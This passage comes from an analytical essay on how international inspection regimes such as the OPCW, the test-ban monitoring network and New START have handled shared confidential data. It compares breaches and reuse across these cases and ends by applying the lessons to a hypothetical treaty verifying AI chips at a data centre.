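The OPCW's known confidentiality breaches involve disputes between governments more than companies' secrets. In April 2018 Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, publicly quoted what he said were a Swiss laboratory's confidential findings for the OPCW on samples from Salisbury, England, where the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal had been poisoned. Lavrov said the laboratory had found traces of a chemical that NATO countries had possessed, and he used this to cast doubt on the investigation. The OPCW replied that the chemical came from a control sample it had added to test the laboratory's work, which implied that at least part of Lavrov's information was real.

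In 2019 internal documents appeared that cast doubt on the OPCW's conclusion about a suspected chlorine attack at Douma in Syria. Investigators reported in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. Their supporters saw them as whistle-blowers whose doubts management had suppressed. The OPCW's head said the two men had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views. Whoever was right, the duty of confidentiality made it harder for outsiders to judge the disputed finding.

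On 13 April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with a hire car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the building's wireless network. The Netherlands expelled the men immediately and published photographs of the equipment in October. Russia called their visit routine. The equipment, which the Dutch seized, is strong evidence of an attempt to steal OPCW data, but it does not show that the officers succeeded.

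These cases provide little evidence of how well the OPCW protects the declarations of ordinary chemical companies. No government is known to have taken a complaint to the OPCW's disputes commission, but a company might never find out that a rival had seen its declaration. If it did, it would have to persuade its government to complain.

### New uses with the members' consent

Governments have openly reused test-ban data for tsunami warnings. The test-ban monitoring network's seismic stations and underwater microphones also detect undersea earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, the members agreed within three months to send data to warning centres as a trial. They made the arrangement permanent in November 2006, and individual centres then signed agreements to receive the data.

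The network's underwater microphones later helped locate an Argentine submarine that sank in November 2017 with 44 people on board, and scientists have used its recordings to study whales. Researchers can apply for data under a contract that limits what they do with it. Secondary use isn't always harmful, and a treaty that banned it completely would have kept earthquake data from the people who warn coastal towns of tsunamis.

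States consent more readily when the data embarrasses nobody. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several of the network's monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data. Their operators blamed communication problems, while a Russian minister pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. The timing looks suspicious but does not prove that Russia switched the stations off.

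### New START's exchange between equals

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each side gave the other a full set of data twice a year, reported movements in between, and accepted up to 18 inspections a year. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Neither made a well-supported public accusation that the other had misused the information it received.

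New START's rules on data mainly restricted what either side could publish. The data included the coordinates of missile silos, and military planners on both sides presumably used whatever improved their target lists. This didn't cause a scandal because both sides had long known where the other's silos were, and each received as much data as it gave. The treaty is therefore good evidence that a reciprocal exchange can last, but weak evidence that the parties used the data only for verification.

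The exchange ended for political reasons. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such bases. He offered no evidence that inspection data had contributed to the attacks. The United States then stopped sending its own twice-yearly data and, from June, most of its notifications. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

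### The cases compared

| Case | Limit on reuse | Reuse or breach | Evidence | Reply | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM intercepts | Staff pledge of secrecy | United States kept material for its own use | Strong: American officials confirmed it | A by-product of helping UNSCOM | Helped to end UNSCOM |
| UNSCOM and the bombing | The same | Inspection files helped to choose targets | Fairly strong, but the extent is unclear | Butler doubted it; officials said the help was moderate | Iraq still more hostile to inspectors |
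| UNMOVIC | UN staff, one-way intelligence | Tapping of Blix's phone | Weak: press report | None confirmed it | None |
| IAEA in Iran | Agency may not tell other states | Scientists' names passed to Israel | Weak: unauthenticated documents | Agency rejects it | One of Iran's reasons for suspending cooperation |
| IAEA reports | Restricted circulation | Leaks to the press | Strong: journalists quote them | Nobody admits to being the source | Leaks continue |
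| OPCW | Duties on staff and members | Lavrov's disclosure, Douma leaks, attempted hacking | Strong for all three | Russia denied hacking; inspectors' supporters defended them | Expulsions and an internal inquiry |
| Test-ban network | Treaty purposes, with scientific use allowed | Tsunami warnings and research | Open | None needed | Wider support for the network |
| New START | Mainly on publication | Probable military use | Inference only | No formal dispute | None; politics ended the exchange |

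### What a clean record is worth

Most of the proven breaches are the kind that become public on their own, such as leaks to newspapers. Outsiders can't see when an inspector quietly passes a file to a spy agency. The UNSCOM eavesdropping lasted almost three years before reporters described it, and they could do so only because the insiders had fallen out. Ritter had resigned in anger, and American officials suspected UN staff of leaking to get rid of Butler.

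If secret breaches are rarely discovered, a regime's clean record is very little evidence that none occurred. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a regime has had one serious secret breach or none, and that such a breach has a 10 per cent chance of becoming known. If nothing comes out, the probability of a breach falls only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). If the chance of discovery were 80 per cent, it would fall to about 17 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.6). Access logs, outside audits and protection for whistle-blowers therefore deter misuse and, by making breaches more likely to be discovered, also make a clean record better evidence that none occurred.

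An accuser's motives are not a reliable guide to whether a charge is true either. Iraq had strong reasons to discredit UNSCOM and turned out to be partly right, while Iran has similar reasons and its most serious charge remains unproven. Better tests are whether anyone independent has seen the documents, whether the accused has confirmed anything against its own interest, and whether the attacker could have got the same facts elsewhere.

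### Why some exchanges lasted

Reciprocity helped protect the data shared under New START, because each government knew that if it abused the other's data, it could expect the same in return. Iraq and Iran lacked this protection because they gave information to bodies their enemies had influence over and received none about those enemies' forces.

Independent staff seem to help, though less than the redesign of UNMOVIC might suggest. IAEA inspectors were already international civil servants, and Iran accused them anyway. Two OPCW inspectors broke their duties even though those duties were strict. UNMOVIC added independence from other people's equipment and bases. The Americans had been able to hide antennas in UNSCOM's camera system because UNSCOM relied on American technicians to install and run it.

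The narrowness of the data matters more. A seismic station can't pick up the radio traffic of a president's bodyguards, while a radio scanner in Baghdad could hardly avoid it. The test-ban members also agreed to let the data be used for tsunami warnings, and the result was public. Ekéus told Security Council members in private that the search for weapons might reveal things about Saddam, but that was not the same as getting their consent, let alone Iraq's.

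The comparison is flawed because the regimes with the worst disputes dealt with countries that had hidden weapons work and feared attack, so they needed more intrusive inspections. Even with better contracts, for example, UNSCOM would still have had to look for weapons among Saddam Hussein's bodyguards. With so few cases, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from good rules and how much from easier circumstances.

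A chip treaty would fall in between. If inspectors only timed signals from the Johor data centre, they would learn little that a spy could use. If they also monitored the site's network to find out who was using 512 missing chips, they would pick up the bank's and the university's traffic too. If they relied on Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, Malaysia and China would have to trust an American company's software, much as Iraq had to trust the Americans who maintained UNSCOM's cameras. The inspectorate could avoid this by owning its equipment, letting engineers from all three countries take it apart before installation, and storing the raw data where no single government could filter it.
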